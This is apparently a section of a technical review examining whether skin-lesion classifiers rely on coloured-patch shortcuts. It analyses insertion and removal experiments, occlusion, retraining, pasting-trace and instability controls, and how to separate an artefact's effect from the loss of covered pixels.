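The removal test splits this gap of 21 percentage points into two parts. Patched images make up about 46% of the benign ones, and the classifier's specificity on them fell from 0.999 to 0.788 after inpainting. With the lower figure, its specificity on the full test set would have been about 0.65, so roughly 10 of the 21 points come from the visible patches. The other 11 or 12 remain after the patches are removed, which suggests that the lesions in those images were easier to recognise as benign in the first place. This split is rough, and the patches' share may be somewhat larger because inpainting shifts scores slightly towards benign.

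A comparison by Rieger and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained one network on all the images and another only on images without patches, and averaged the results over three runs.

| | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all images | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Trained without patched images | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The second network could not have learned that a patch means a benign lesion, because it never saw a patch in training. Adding the patched images to the test set still raised its AUC by five points. Either the lesions next to patches are easier to classify, or an unfamiliar patch happens to lower the score this network gives an image too. Either way, a gap between the results with and without patched images is not by itself a measure of reliance on the shortcut.

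Whether the inflation shows up also depends on the measure. Rieger and colleagues' ordinary network had an F1 score of 0.56 on both versions of the test set. F1 ignores benign images that the classifier labels correctly, and almost all the patched images would have been of this kind if the network behaved like Nauta and colleagues'.

### Why insertion changed more verdicts than removal

Inserting a patch changed the classification more than three times as often as removing one, even though, judging by the similarity figures, insertion seems to have altered the images slightly less. Nauta and colleagues explain that patches tend to accompany the "easier" benign images. After the patch is removed, the image still shows a lesion that looks clearly harmless, and the classifier usually classifies it correctly. This fits the specificity of 0.788 after removal, far above the 0.537 for benign images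 that never had a patch. It also fits the fact that the patches probably came from a study of schoolchildren, because inpainting removes the sticker and leaves the child's mole.

The classifier called 320 of the cancer images malignant before coloured patches were added, but missed 251 of those cancers afterwards. The features that had led it to call them malignant were still in the images, but the patch outweighed them.

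Part of the difference is arithmetic, though. In the simplified model from the first section, a patch lowers the log-odds of malignancy by 3. A benign image with a patch and a score of 0.01 has log-odds of about −4.6. Removing the patch raises them to −1.6, a score of 0.17, so the verdict stays benign. A melanoma with a score of 0.80 has log-odds of about 1.4. Adding the patch lowers them to −1.6, a score of 0.17, so the verdict changes to benign. The patch has the same weight in both images, but the score moves by 0.16 in the first and 0.63 in the second.

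The benign images started close to zero and had to reach 0.4 for their classification to change, but they rose by only 0.268 on average. The gap between 21.1% and 69.5% therefore doesn't prove that patches influence the classifier more strongly when the lesion is a cancer. They may still do so, since no training image combined a cancer with a patch. Checking this would require the change in log-odds for each image, which the paper doesn't report.

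Another reason not to attribute the whole drop in sensitivity to the shortcut is that inserted patches also lowered sensitivity, although by less, in a classifier that Nauta and colleagues trained on images from which they had removed the patches.

### How far the result can be generalised

The experiment tested only one network, VGG16, which was already an old design in 2021. Nauta and colleagues adapted only its last layers, so it had little opportunity to develop features for telling melanomas from moles. A network that adapts all its layers to skin images might extract more evidence from the lesion and depend less on the patch, or it might learn to detect patches more reliably, and this experiment doesn't show which.

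The paper also gives results for only one training run on the unaltered images. Rieger and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same training procedure gave nearly the same AUC, with a standard deviation below 0.006. That is only partly reassuring, because the AUC comes from images in which cancers never have patches. Two networks could give nearly the same outputs on all of those images and still respond differently to a melanoma with a patch beside it.

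The patches and the cancers came from the same archive as the training data, and coloured patches were the only artefact tested. The paper does not break the results down by the colour, size or position of the patch. Mikołajczyk and colleagues found that the effect of a pasted ruler depended heavily on which ruler they used, and the same could be true of patches. If so, the 69.5% would be an average over some patches that flip the classification of nearly every cancer and others that flip few. Nauta and colleagues suggest looking at which types of patch cause the largest changes.

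Nauta and colleagues chose a decision threshold of 0.4 after looking at the distribution of scores in each class, but they do not say whether those scores came from training or test images. Choosing a threshold on the test images can make sensitivity and specificity look slightly better than they are. That is very unlikely to explain the fall from 88.6% to 19.1%, and the changes in score do not depend on the threshold. However, the paper reports flip rates only at 0.4, so the 69.5% applies only to that threshold.

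A clinic would probably not accept this threshold, because the classifier called 46% of the benign lesions without patches malignant. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms, but the classifier would then detect fewer cancers even without patches. Most of the cancers it still detected would score above the threshold by a smaller margin, so a patch could probably make it miss a larger share of them.

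### Tests on newer networks

No published study seems to have repeated this experiment with a newer network, pasting coloured patches into images of cancers and counting how many classifications change to benign. Several later studies are similar in some respects.

The nearest is by Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*. They trained three networks on ISIC 2019, a collection with eight types of lesion, cut what they call band-aids out of images that had them and pasted these into test images. The band-aids are probably the same objects as the coloured patches, since Rieger and colleagues use both words for them. This is how the networks performed before any attempt to correct them:

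| Network | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, band-aids added | F1, original images | F1, band-aids added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 71.5% | 73.9% | 59.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 76.8% | 79.1% | 68.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.4% | 80.1% | 81.8% | 72.2% |

All three networks lost accuracy, so VGG16 is not the only one sensitive to the patches. VGG16 lost 8.6 percentage points and the two newer designs lost less, 6.5 and 5.3, but three networks are too few to show a trend.

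A flip rate for cancers can't be calculated from these figures, because accuracy is averaged over all eight types of lesion. In this collection, band-aids appear with ordinary moles. If an added band-aid pushes the classifier towards "mole", its verdicts on real moles stay correct and keep the average up, while the errors fall on the other types, which include both cancers and harmless lesions. A five-point drop in accuracy could therefore reflect either a large or a small drop among melanomas. Pahde and colleagues also warn that a pasted artefact may cover clinically informative parts of the image, which limits the comparison.

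Work on more recent network designs has mostly used artefacts associated with malignancy. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) included ResNet50 and a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of small tiles. They confirm that band-aids occur only with benign moles in ISIC 2019. For their controlled experiment, however, they inserted a black circle like the edge of a microscope's field of view, which they had added to 20% of the melanomas. This associated the circle with malignancy, so inserting it can reveal false alarms but doesn't test whether an artefact makes the classifier miss a cancer.

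Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) summarise the result of Nauta and colleagues, but their own experiments with the network InceptionResNetV2 examine dark corners. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a test on a model that handles both text and images. The experimenters added four purple dots to each synthetic picture of skin and measured the change in the log-probability of "malignant". Because the pictures were synthetic, the test included no confirmed cancers that the model could miss.

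Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained ten copies of VGG-16 on ISIC 2019 after adding a microscope-like artefact to between 0% and 90% of the melanomas. The larger the share of melanomas with the artefact, the more of the classifier's accuracy depended on it. If the same holds for benign-associated artefacts, the flip rate that Nauta and colleagues measured depends on the share of benign images with a patch, which is 46% in their archive, and a classifier trained on a collection with fewer patches should flip less often.

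## How much of the effect comes from the artefact covering the lesion?

Pasting a coloured patch into a photograph also removes the pixels underneath. If those pixels showed part of the tumour, covering the same spot with black tape might lower the malignancy score just as much, so a benign verdict wouldn't be evidence of a shortcut.

In the simplified model from the first section, *s* stands for everything in the image except the patch, and *c* is the weight of the patch. If the patch hides something, *s* changes to *s*′, and the log-odds of malignancy change by

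(*s*′ − *s*) + *c*

Here *s*′ − *s* is the effect of covering and *c* is the effect of the shortcut. An insertion test measures only the sum.

### What a patch can hide

A patch on the lesion hides colours and structures that may be signs of melanoma. How much this matters depends on which part the patch covers, because the most suspicious structures may occupy only a small part of the lesion.

A patch across the lesion's border can have a large effect on the classifier's score while hiding few pixels. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS*, cite dermatologists' ABCD rule (asymmetry, border, colour and diameter) as a way to classify lesions by shape. A patch across the edge can change the apparent asymmetry, border and diameter at once. The score could rise or fall, since the lesion looks smaller but may also seem to have an odd, abrupt edge.

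A patch that lies entirely on the surrounding skin may still hide information useful for diagnosis. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) lists the transition at the lesion's edge, local contrast, redness and surrounding pigmentation as context that can support a diagnosis. Excluding images in which the patch touches the lesion doesn't prevent this loss of information.

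Experiments that hide the skin around a lesion give mixed results on how much that skin matters. Mahbod, Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation on the Performance of Dermatoscopic Image Classification*, trained the same network on differently prepared versions of 2,150 ISIC images and tested it on 600 others prepared the same way. They used lesion outlines drawn by experts.

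| Version of the images | AUC for melanoma |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 87.2% |
| Surrounding skin blacked out | 82.5% |
| Surrounding skin blacked out, lesion enlarged to fill the frame | 87.5% |
| Image cropped around the lesion, with a margin of skin | 89.4% |

Only the drop to 82.5% was statistically significant. That drop disappeared when Mahbod and colleagues also enlarged the lesion, perhaps because the extra detail made up for the missing skin or because the skin had contributed little. Images that kept a margin of skin gave the highest figure, but it was not significantly better than the figure for whole images.

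Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag (2021), in *The Effects of Masking in Melanoma Image Classification with CNNs*, trained VGG16 networks to distinguish melanomas from moles and blacked out everything except the lesion and a thin margin. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 87.0% because specificity fell from 93.3% to 88.4%. Sensitivity was 76.3% before masking and 78.5% after, so hiding the surrounding skin did not make the networks miss more melanomas. Nunnari and colleagues leave open whether the networks had been using a bias in the dataset or real information in the skin.

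Their heat maps fit this result. In the unmasked images, the map concentrated on the centre for 795 of the 849 melanomas that the networks detected, and on the edges for 258 of the 264 that they missed. If most of the evidence for malignancy comes from the lesion, a patch on the skin near the edge of the image should remove little of it. Such maps are coarse, though, and both groups trained new networks on the masked images, so those networks could adapt to the covered areas, unlike a finished classifier that was never trained on such images.

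### Removing overlapping images by hand

Nauta and colleagues identified the overlapping patches by eye and kept 361 of the 492 cancers. This deals with patches that plainly cover the lesion, but it relies on someone's judgement of where a lesion ends, and melanomas often have blurred edges. They give no rule for borderline cases and don't report whether a second person checked them.

Nauta and colleagues also compared the results for the 361 cancers with those for all 492 and "observed no significant differences". They do not report the numbers or name a test. The comparison is also weak because the 361 cancers make up most of the 492, which dilutes any difference between cancers with and without overlap.

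Suppose patches had flipped 111 of the 131 cancers they overlapped (85%), compared with 69.5% of the other 361. The flip rate for all 492 would then be 73.6%, about four points above the rate for the 361. Comparing the 492 with the 361 as if they were separate groups would give a p-value of about 0.19, which is not significant, whereas comparing the 131 with the 361 would give a p-value below 0.001. The finding of "no significant differences" therefore does not rule out a substantial effect of covering among the cancers that the patches overlapped.

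### Which cancers the exclusion removed

Removing images also changes which cancers the result describes. Nauta and colleagues removed 131 of the 492 cancers, leaving 361. The classifier's sensitivity was 0.902 on all 492 but 0.886 on those in the insertion test, though the paper doesn't explicitly say that these were the 361. If they were, the classifier detected 444 of the 492 cancers and 320 of the 361, so it must have detected 124 of the 131 removed.

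| | Cancers | Detected without a patch | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 492 | 444 | 90.2% |
| Kept | 361 | 320 | 88.6% |
| Removed (inferred) | 131 | 124 | 94.7% |

The paper also gives both sensitivities for a second classifier, which Nauta and colleagues trained on images with the patches removed. By the same subtraction, this classifier again detected 124 of the 131 removed cancers, compared with 303 of the 361 kept cancers (84%). The difference in detection rate is borderline for the original classifier (p between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on the test) and clearer for the second (p about 0.002). The two results are not independent, because they come from the same images, but both suggest that the removed cancers were easier to detect.

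Lesion size is a likely reason. Large lesions leave less room for a patch, so overlap is more likely, and they are probably also easier to recognise as malignant. The paper reports no lesion sizes, so this is a guess.

The selection could have made the flip rate look higher than it would be for all cancers. Cancers that are easier to detect probably have higher scores, so a patch beside them would have to lower the score further to change the verdict. If none of the 131 had flipped, the overall flip rate would have been 251 out of 492, or 51%, which still means that the classifier newly missed half of all the cancers. If all 124 detected ones had flipped, the rate would have been 76%.

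Sizikova and colleagues built a similar selection into a simulator of skin images. It adds colour charts and rulers only when the lesion is small, and places them near the edges to avoid hiding the lesion. They made 10,000 images with hair but only 3,988 with rulers. A test that inserted charts or rulers under the same rule would measure their effect only on images of small lesions.

### Filling the same area with generated skin

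The second safeguard of Nauta and colleagues tests more directly whether the score drops because the patch covers the lesion. For each inserted patch, they took the original photograph and inpainted the area that the patch had covered, which removed the same pixels without adding a patch. If the missing pixels had caused the drop in score, inpainting should have caused a similar drop.

The scores of the inpainted images stayed much closer to those of the originals than to those of the images with patches. Nauta and colleagues conclude that the patches themselves caused the effect, not their location. This is good evidence for patches that don't visibly overlap the lesion. It also accounts for the loss of surrounding skin, which removing images by hand could not address.

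The paper shows this result only in plots of the scores and gives no flip rate. Scores can stay close to the originals for most images while those of a few cancers cross the threshold, so the number of flips due to covering is unknown.

Nauta and colleagues also ran a check that gives a rough idea of how much covering the lesion matters. They inpainted random regions near the edges of the image, shaped roughly like patches, without excluding those that touched the lesion. Sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870, a net loss of 16 out of 492 cancers. Many of the images with the largest drops in score had a partly covered lesion. Covering a lesion can therefore lower the score on its own, but the net loss of 3 percentage points is small compared with the 69.5-point loss with patches. The regions were not in the same places as the patches and may have been smaller.

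The second classifier lost more sensitivity from random inpainting, dropping from 0.868 to 0.793, with a net 37 more cancers missed. Its training data contained inpainted regions only in benign images, where patches had been, so it may have learned to treat inpainted skin as a sign of a benign lesion. Nauta and colleagues raise this possibility but see little evidence for it. If it's true, inpainting itself would make that classifier more likely to call a lesion benign, regardless of what it covers.

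Inpainting is also harder to interpret when the area includes part of the lesion. The inpainting network might paint healthy skin over that part, which makes the lesion look smaller and adds false evidence that it is harmless. Or it might continue the lesion's colour into the gap and restore some of the evidence of cancer. The same-area check is therefore most reliable for patches on plain skin, where covering the lesion is the least likely explanation for the effect.

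### Measuring overlap instead of removing it

A better test would start from an outline of each lesion. A program could then look for a position where the patch doesn't touch the lesion, and the experimenter could move the patch there instead of discarding the image. Only lesions that nearly fill the frame would leave no room for the patch, and the experimenter could report those separately.

Automatic lesion outlines need checking because they can miss part of the lesion. Mahbod and colleagues trained a network to draw outlines and compared them with experts' outlines. On average, the overlap was 76% of the total area covered by either outline. If both outlines are the same size, about 14% of the lesion lies outside the automatic one. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) derived outlines from a classifier's heat maps and got an average of only 42%, which would leave about 41% of the lesion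 outside on the same assumption. A patch could avoid such an outline and still hide much of the tumour. Expert outlines, widened by a safety margin, are a better guide for placing the patch.

The experimenter should also record how much each patch hides:

overlap fraction = (lesion pixels under the patch) / (all lesion pixels)

A patch can hide much of a lesion's border but little of its area, so it makes sense to record theshares of both that are covered. The simulator of Sizikova and colleagues produces exact masks of both lesion and artefact, so these shares would be easy to compute. But its lesions don't represent any particular disease, and the group deliberately ran no diagnostic tests on them, so the simulator can't replace photographs of confirmed cancers.

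With these records, the experimenter can compare flip rates at different levels of overlap. The same cancers should be used at each level, for example by moving a patch from beside each lesion to positions where it covers 10%, 25% and 50% of the lesion. Using different cancers at each level would mix up the effect of covering with that of lesion size. Covering explains little of the effect if the flip rate is already high at zero overlap and rises only slightly, and most of it if the rate starts near zero and climbs.

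The test also needs a neutral object with the same shape and position as the patch, to show the effect of covering alone. No object is perfectly neutral. A grey disc might lower the score just because it is unfamiliar to the classifier. Attia and Mukherjee, who repaint the skin around lesions to train more robust classifiers, warn that a constant colour is an easy cue to learn, so they use textured skin tones instead. Their editing method also suits an insertion test because it copies the lesion pixel for pixel. They avoided image generators partly because a generator could alter the lesion's border or pigment without anyone noticing. Using two or three neutral objects would show whether the result depends on which object is chosen.

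### Splitting the effect into two parts

Suppose an experimenter tests 200 cancers that a classifier detects and places objects in three ways. These numbers are invented.

| Object and position | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral object over part of the lesion | 24 | 12% |
| Coloured patch over the same part | 130 | 65% |
| Coloured patch beside the lesion | 90 | 45% |

One way to separate the two effects is to subtract the effect of the neutral object from that of the patch in the same position. Of the 65%, covering the lesion then accounts for 12 percentage points and the artefact for the other 53. Another way is to start from the effect of the patch beside the lesion, where it covers none of the lesion. The artefact then accounts for 45 points and covering for 20.

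The two answers differ because some cancers flip for more than one reason. Assume that covering and the patch's colour can only lower the score. The 130 flips could then divide like this:

| What is enough to change the verdict | Cancers |
|---|---|
| The patch's colour, but not covering | 78 |
| Covering, but not the patch's colour | 12 |
| Either of them alone | 12 |
| Only both together | 28 |

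The 28 cancers in the last row flipped only when the lesion was covered and the artefact was what covered it, so their flips can't be attributed to either factor alone. Subtracting the neutral object's flips wrongly attributes them to the artefact, while starting from the flips caused by the patch beside the lesion wrongly attributes them to covering.

In the first section, for example, the melanoma's score fell from 0.90 to 0.31. Suppose that covering the lesion caused half of the drop in log-odds and the patch's colour caused the other half. Either change alone would leave the score at about 0.67, which still counts as malignant, so the classifier would miss the cancer only if both changes were present.

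Subtracting average changes in log-odds instead of flip rates avoids the problem with the threshold. It still assumes that the two effects are additive, which may not be true of a neural network. Both kinds of subtraction also fail if the neutral object affects the score other than by hiding pixels, or if the measurements being subtracted come from different cancers. The most useful single figure for diagnosing a shortcut is therefore the flip rate with the patch beside the lesion, provided that a neutral object in the same place causes few flips.

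### Overlap in real photographs

Overlap between the artefact and the lesion makes it harder to tell why a classifier fails, but it is part of the risk of failure in use, because artefacts in real photographs sometimes cover the lesion. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, marked the artefacts in the ISIC 2019 collection and note that ink can lie on the lesion itself and that hairs cross lesions and obscure their texture and borders. A missed melanoma is just as harmful to the patient whether the classifier missed it because of a hidden border or a shortcut.

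A test of the total risk should therefore place artefacts where they occur in practice, including on lesions. Nauta and colleagues had good reason to leave out the 131 overlapping cancers, since they wanted to measure reliance on patches, but an estimate of missed diagnoses should include them. The test should not place patches at random either, since whoever attaches a sticker usually tries not to cover the mole. Sizikova and colleagues say they based their rule about small lesions on patient images, which suggests that charts and rulers seldom appear with large ones.

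No one seems to have published how often real artefacts cover lesions, or how much of the lesion they cover. The artefact labels from Gómez-Martínez and colleagues record only whether an artefact is visible anywhere in the image. Wegley and colleagues provide pixel masks for 3,445 images with ruler marks and 621 with ink, which could be combined with lesion outlines to calculate the overlap fraction for each image. Their masks don't include coloured patches, which in this archive appear only beside benign lesions, so photographs taken in clinics would still be needed to show how a patch would lie next to a melanoma.

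## Does a flip prove that the classifier learned to read the artefact as a sign of benignity?

A flip proves that adding the artefact changed the verdict, but not that the classifier learned in training to treat the artefact as a sign of a benign lesion. The malignancy score can also fall because the artefact covers part of the lesion, because such an object was absent from the training images, or because the editing left a trace. Some verdicts are so unstable that almost any change to the image would flip them. These explanations predict different results, so an experimenter can test each one with a control.

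### A classifier that had never seen a patch

The coloured-patch experiment itself gives the best reason for caution. Nauta and colleagues replaced every patch in the training images with generated skin and trained the same network design again. Unless the inpainting left remnants, the new training images contained no patches, so the retrained classifier could not have learned from them that patches accompany benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues then gave it the same insertion test as the original classifier.

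| | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, without → with patch | 88.6% → 19.1% | 83.9% → 51.2% |
| Cancers whose score fell | 98.9% | 93.4% |
| Mean absolute change in score | 0.462 | 0.206 |
| Overall flip rate | 69.5% | 33.5% |
| Flip rate among detected cancers | 78% | 40% |

The last row is calculated. Across 361 images, the retrained classifier detected 303 cancers before insertion and 185 after it, a net loss of 118. A 33.5% share of the images is 121. These figures are consistent if 121 cancers flipped to benign and 3 flipped to malignant. So about a third of the cancers flipped to benign in a classifier that had no opportunity to learn the shortcut.

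Nauta and colleagues did not expect this. Covering did not seem to explain it, so they suggested that the patches might be "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike anything in the training images, which would make the classifier's output unreliable.

The simplified model from the first section helps explain how this could happen. No image in the retrained classifier's training data had a patch, so training left the patch's weight, *c*, at whatever value it already had instead of setting it to zero.

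In a real network, a patch activates general detectors for colour, edges and shape, which training has already weighted to separate moles from melanomas. The patch changes the score as a side effect of these weights. The change can still be large, and it can go in the same direction in almost every image, because similar patches activate similar detectors. An unfamiliar object can therefore lower nearly all the scores, as it did here, even if the classifier never learned to link the object to the benign label.

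### Why subtracting the two flip rates gives only a rough answer

The difference between 69.5 and 33.5, 36 percentage points, is only a rough guide to how much the learned association contributed and how much came from everything else. The comparison has some merit because both classifiers used the same fixed feature-extracting layers, and both had to deal with pasted patches that might hide some skin or have unnatural edges. Their scores on unaltered images also agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.95 for cancers and 0.97 for benign lesions without patches. For benign lesions with patches, the correlation was only 0.52, so retraining seems to have changed mainly how the classifier handles patched images.

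But only the original classifier had trained on images with patches, roughly 7,200 of them, so the only new thing in its test was the combination of a patch with a melanoma. The retrained classifier's 33.5% may largely measure a response to an unfamiliar object, which the original classifier may not have had. In that case, subtracting 33.5 from 69.5 removes too much, and the learned association accounts for more than 36 points. The association accounts for less if the unusual combination affected the original classifier more than the unfamiliar object affected the retrained one.

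The difference between the two flip rates also depends on the decision threshold. With patches inserted, the retrained classifier's scores clustered around the threshold of 0.4, whereas many of the original's were far below it. At a threshold of 0.3, the retrained classifier would probably have detected many of its 121 flipped cancers, but the original would have detected far fewer of its 251, so the difference would have been more than 36 points.

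The subtraction also can't be used to find how many cancers flipped only in the original classifier, because Nauta and colleagues don't report which cancers flipped in both classifiers. At least 11 flipped in both, since 251 and 121 add up to 372 and there were only 361 cancers, and at most 121 did. Therefore, between 130 and 240 cancers (36% to 66%) flipped only in the original classifier. The subtraction gives the lowest value in this range.

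A fairer control would be a classifier trained on images in which patches are equally common beside benign and malignant lesions, so that it is exposed to patches but can't use them to predict the diagnosis. The experimenter could then compare its flip rate with that of the original classifier. The patches would have to be pasted into both classes, because if only the cancers contained pasted patches, their edges would become a new shortcut to "malignant".

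An easier control is to insert an unfamiliar object into images and run the original classifier on them. Mikołajczyk and colleagues used red circles for this purpose in 2020, and the circles changed the scores only slightly on average. But they tested a different network, so their result is weak evidence of how VGG16 would respond to an unfamiliar object the size of a patch.

The removal test is better evidence that the original classifier had learned to use patches. The patches in those benign photographs were real, and the classifier's training data had included both such patches and the kind of mole beside them. Removing the patches still changed 21.1% of the original classifier's verdicts, compared with 0.6% for the retrained classifier, whose scores moved by 0.044 on average.

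That contrast probably overstates the difference somewhat. The retrained classifier had trained on benign images with inpainted patches, so it had learned to call images like the altered test images benign. But this objection doesn't affect the result for the original classifier, which had never seen inpainted skin. The random inpainting check showed that inpainting alone pushes its scores slightly towards benign, not malignant.

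### Traces of the pasting

A pasted object can have a hard outline, or lighting or blur that doesn't match the rest of the photograph. A classifier might respond to these traces, which a photograph of a real sticker would not have.

Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (*Patch Shortcuts*, 2021) tested for this with street scenes. They trained ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, to decide whether a picture contains a car, and it was right 97.5% of the time. They then looked for small squares that seemed to count as evidence for a car but contained no part of one, such as a square showing trash cans or a kerb. To find them, they used a second network that scores small regions of the image separately, showing which ones count as evidence for a car.

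They copied each of these squares to 198 positions in its own image, one at a time, and counted how often ResNet-50 then wrongly reported a car. (These "patches" are squares of ordinary scenery, not stickers.) For comparison, they did this with random squares from car-free areas and with two altered versions of the suspicious squares. One version had its pixels shuffled, which keeps the colours but destroys the picture, and the other had every pixel set to the square's average colour. Both altered versions still have edges that don't fit their surroundings.

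| Pasted square | Mean number of positions that caused an error, out of 198 | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious square, intact | 20.59 | 10.4% |
| Random car-free square | 11.86 | 6.0% |
| Suspicious square, averaged | 7.98 | 4.0% |
| Suspicious square, shuffled | 5.27 | 2.7% |

Rosenzweig and colleagues conclude that edges and other traces of pasting have their own effect, but that it is minor compared with that of the square's content. The mean effect is larger than "minor" suggests, since shuffled squares caused about a quarter as many errors as intact ones, and averaged squares about two fifths. The medians support the conclusion better, because in a typical image the altered squares caused an error in fewer than two positions. A few susceptible images must have raised the means.

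The random squares caused more than half as many errors as the suspicious ones, although nobody had chosen them for their effect. Without this comparison, an experimenter could easily have attributed all the errors from the suspicious squares to a shortcut.

These controls don't transfer directly to coloured patches. A patch is nearly uniform in colour, so shuffling or averaging its pixels would barely change its appearance, and any learned response to its colour would remain. A better control would be a piece of plain skin, cut from another photograph in the shape of a patch and pasted in the same way, which would keep the outline and mismatched lighting without the sticker.

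Nauta and colleagues report no such control. Their generated skin blends into its surroundings, so it tests the effect of hiding skin but not the effect of a mismatched edge. The retrained classifier provides indirect evidence, since its 33.5% includes any effect of the pasted patches' edges. The original classifier had not trained on pasted images either, so there is no obvious reason why it would respond more strongly to those edges than the retrained one.

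### Marks drawn on skin and marks added by computer

The most direct way to test whether digital editing gives realistic results is to put a real mark on real skin, as Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) did in *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They tested a commercial classifier on 107 moles and 23 melanomas, with and without the ink marks that surgeons draw beside a lesion. For the moles, they drew the marks on the patients' skin. For the melanomas, they added the marks to the images digitally.

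For the 20 moles tested with both kinds of mark, the mean malignancy score was 0.15 without a mark, 0.52 with a physical mark and 0.59 with a digital one. The digital marks therefore raised the score by 0.44, about a fifth more than the 0.37 from real ink. With only 20 moles, it's hard to know whether that difference was chance. But most of the effect also appeared with real ink, so traces of the digital editing can't be the main cause.

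The marks reduced specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, as the classifier correctly called 90 of the 107 moles benign without marks but only 49 with them. Sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100% because the classifier detected the one melanoma it had previously missed.

These errors are false alarms, not missed cancers. A likely reason is that doctors mark suspicious lesions before removing them, so ink accompanied cancers more often in the training images. The rise in scores is evidence against the idea that any added object disturbs a classifier and makes it fall back on "benign", because ink would then have lowered the scores too. Instead, ink raised the scores and coloured patches, which accompanied benign lesions, lowered them, as we would expect if the classifiers had learned both associations.

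The two results come from different classifiers, though, and rulers don't fit the pattern. In the experiments by Mikołajczyk and colleagues, rulers were more common in malignant images, yet inserting them mostly changed verdicts to benign. The direction of the change is useful evidence about what the classifier learned, but it isn't proof on its own.

The comparison of real and digital marks also covers only ink and moles. None of the studies discussed so far includes a photograph of a melanoma with a real coloured sticker beside it, so it is unknown how closely a pasted patch imitates a real sticker in such a photograph.

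### Verdicts that change without an artefact

When an experimenter marks a mole and photographs it again, the angle, the light or the pressure of the instrument may also change slightly, and this may change the classifier's score. Editing the image digitally avoids this problem. But a classifier that changes its verdict after trivial alterations will also produce some flips when an experimenter adds an artefact, whether or not it has learned anything about that artefact.

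In a 2026 poster from Heidelberg, *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues measured how often this happens with Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial classifier. They took 2,744 dermoscopic images of 385 lesions, about seven per lesion. Some were simple repeats, and others varied the zoom between 30× and 40× or rotated the view in 90-degree steps. On the first image of each lesion, the classifier detected 91.9% of the cancers and correctly identified 87.8% of the benign lesions.

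Between images of the same lesion, the score changed by 0.102 on average, and the probability of a changed verdict was 7.5% (95% confidence interval 5.8% to 9.2%). Zimmermann and colleagues describe the classifier as highly robust, which is fair for a device of this kind, but a flip rate of a few percent could still arise without any artefact.

Unlike the flip rate in an insertion test, the 7.5% includes changes in both directions, and 81% of the lesions were benign. The poster gives no separate figure for cancers. If the images were spread evenly over the lesions and every change had happened in a cancer, the rate for cancers would have been about 39%. Even that very unlikely rate is well below the 69.5% that Nauta and colleagues measured. However, they used a different classifier, and nobody has reported how often its classifications change between repeated photographs of the same lesion.

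The direction of the changes is another reason to doubt that instability explains their result. If the verdicts were unstable, some of the 41 cancers that started below the threshold should have changed from benign to malignant, but every change went from malignant to benign.

Smaller effects are harder to interpret. When Mikołajczyk and colleagues inserted rulers in 2022, an average of 81 out of 7,530 verdicts changed, or 1.1%. In Heidelberg, a new photograph changed 7.5% of a different classifier's verdicts. Both figures include changes in either direction and for both diagnoses. The ruler's changes were strongly skewed towards benign, which suggests more than random instability, but measuring how much more would require a baseline from the same classifier.

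Other classifiers may be less stable than Moleanalyzer-Pro. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (2021) describes tests of melanoma classifiers on ordinary, unselected images. Simple changes such as rotation led to false positives or false negatives for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test dataset. A baseline from a different classifier or set of images is therefore a poor substitute for one measured in the same test.

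An experimenter who tries many patches on each cancer, and counts it as flipped if any of them succeeds, should give the harmless changes in the baseline just as many attempts. If each repeat has a 7.5% chance of changing the verdict, independently of the others, the probability of at least one change in six repeats is 1 − 0.925⁶, or 37%. The true figure is probably lower, because borderline lesions are likely to account for most of the changed verdicts.

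*Clinically Relevant Vulnerabilities of Deep Machine Learning Systems for Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2021), a letter by Xinyi Du-Harpur and colleagues, shows that simple changes in colour balance or rotation could make a classifier that separates melanomas from moles call melanomas benign. According to Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020), the team retrained the model on different data and found similar weaknesses.

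Du-Harpur and colleagues call these changes adversarial attacks, meaning alterations chosen because they make a classifier fail. Their examples prove that such flips are possible, but we can't tell from them how often an ordinary change of colour or angle would cause one. The Heidelberg poster is the better source for that. The letter adds a clear case of cancers flipping to benign after a change that has no obvious connection to either diagnosis.

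Some image-processing programs correct a photograph's colours according to its average colour. If such a program runs after a large blue patch is inserted, it will change the colour of the lesion, and the classifier could then miss the cancer because of that change rather than the patch itself. Nauta and colleagues describe no such correction, so this probably didn't affect their result, but anyone testing a finished product should find out whether it adjusts colours automatically.

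To control for instability, the experimenter makes several harmless changes to each image of a cancer, such as a small rotation or a slight shift in colour, and counts the flips to benign in the same way as for the artefact. If harmless changes flip 6% of the detected cancers and a patch flips 9%, instability could account for most of the patch's flips. It could not account for most of them if the patch flipped 78%, even if harmless changes flipped 20%.

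### Planting a shortcut on purpose

The controls so far guard against seeing a shortcut that isn't there, but the test could also miss a real one. To check for this, the experimenter can use a *positive control*, which means training a classifier on images with a planted artefact, so that the shortcut is known in advance, and seeing whether the test detects it.

The classifiers that Rane and colleagues trained with a microscope-like artefact in some of the melanoma images can serve this purpose. To measure each classifier's reliance on the artefact, they compared its balanced accuracy (the average detection rate over all types of lesion) on the same test images with and without the artefact. The difference grew from 0.2 percentage points when 10% of the training melanoma images had the artefact to 7.0 points when 90% did.

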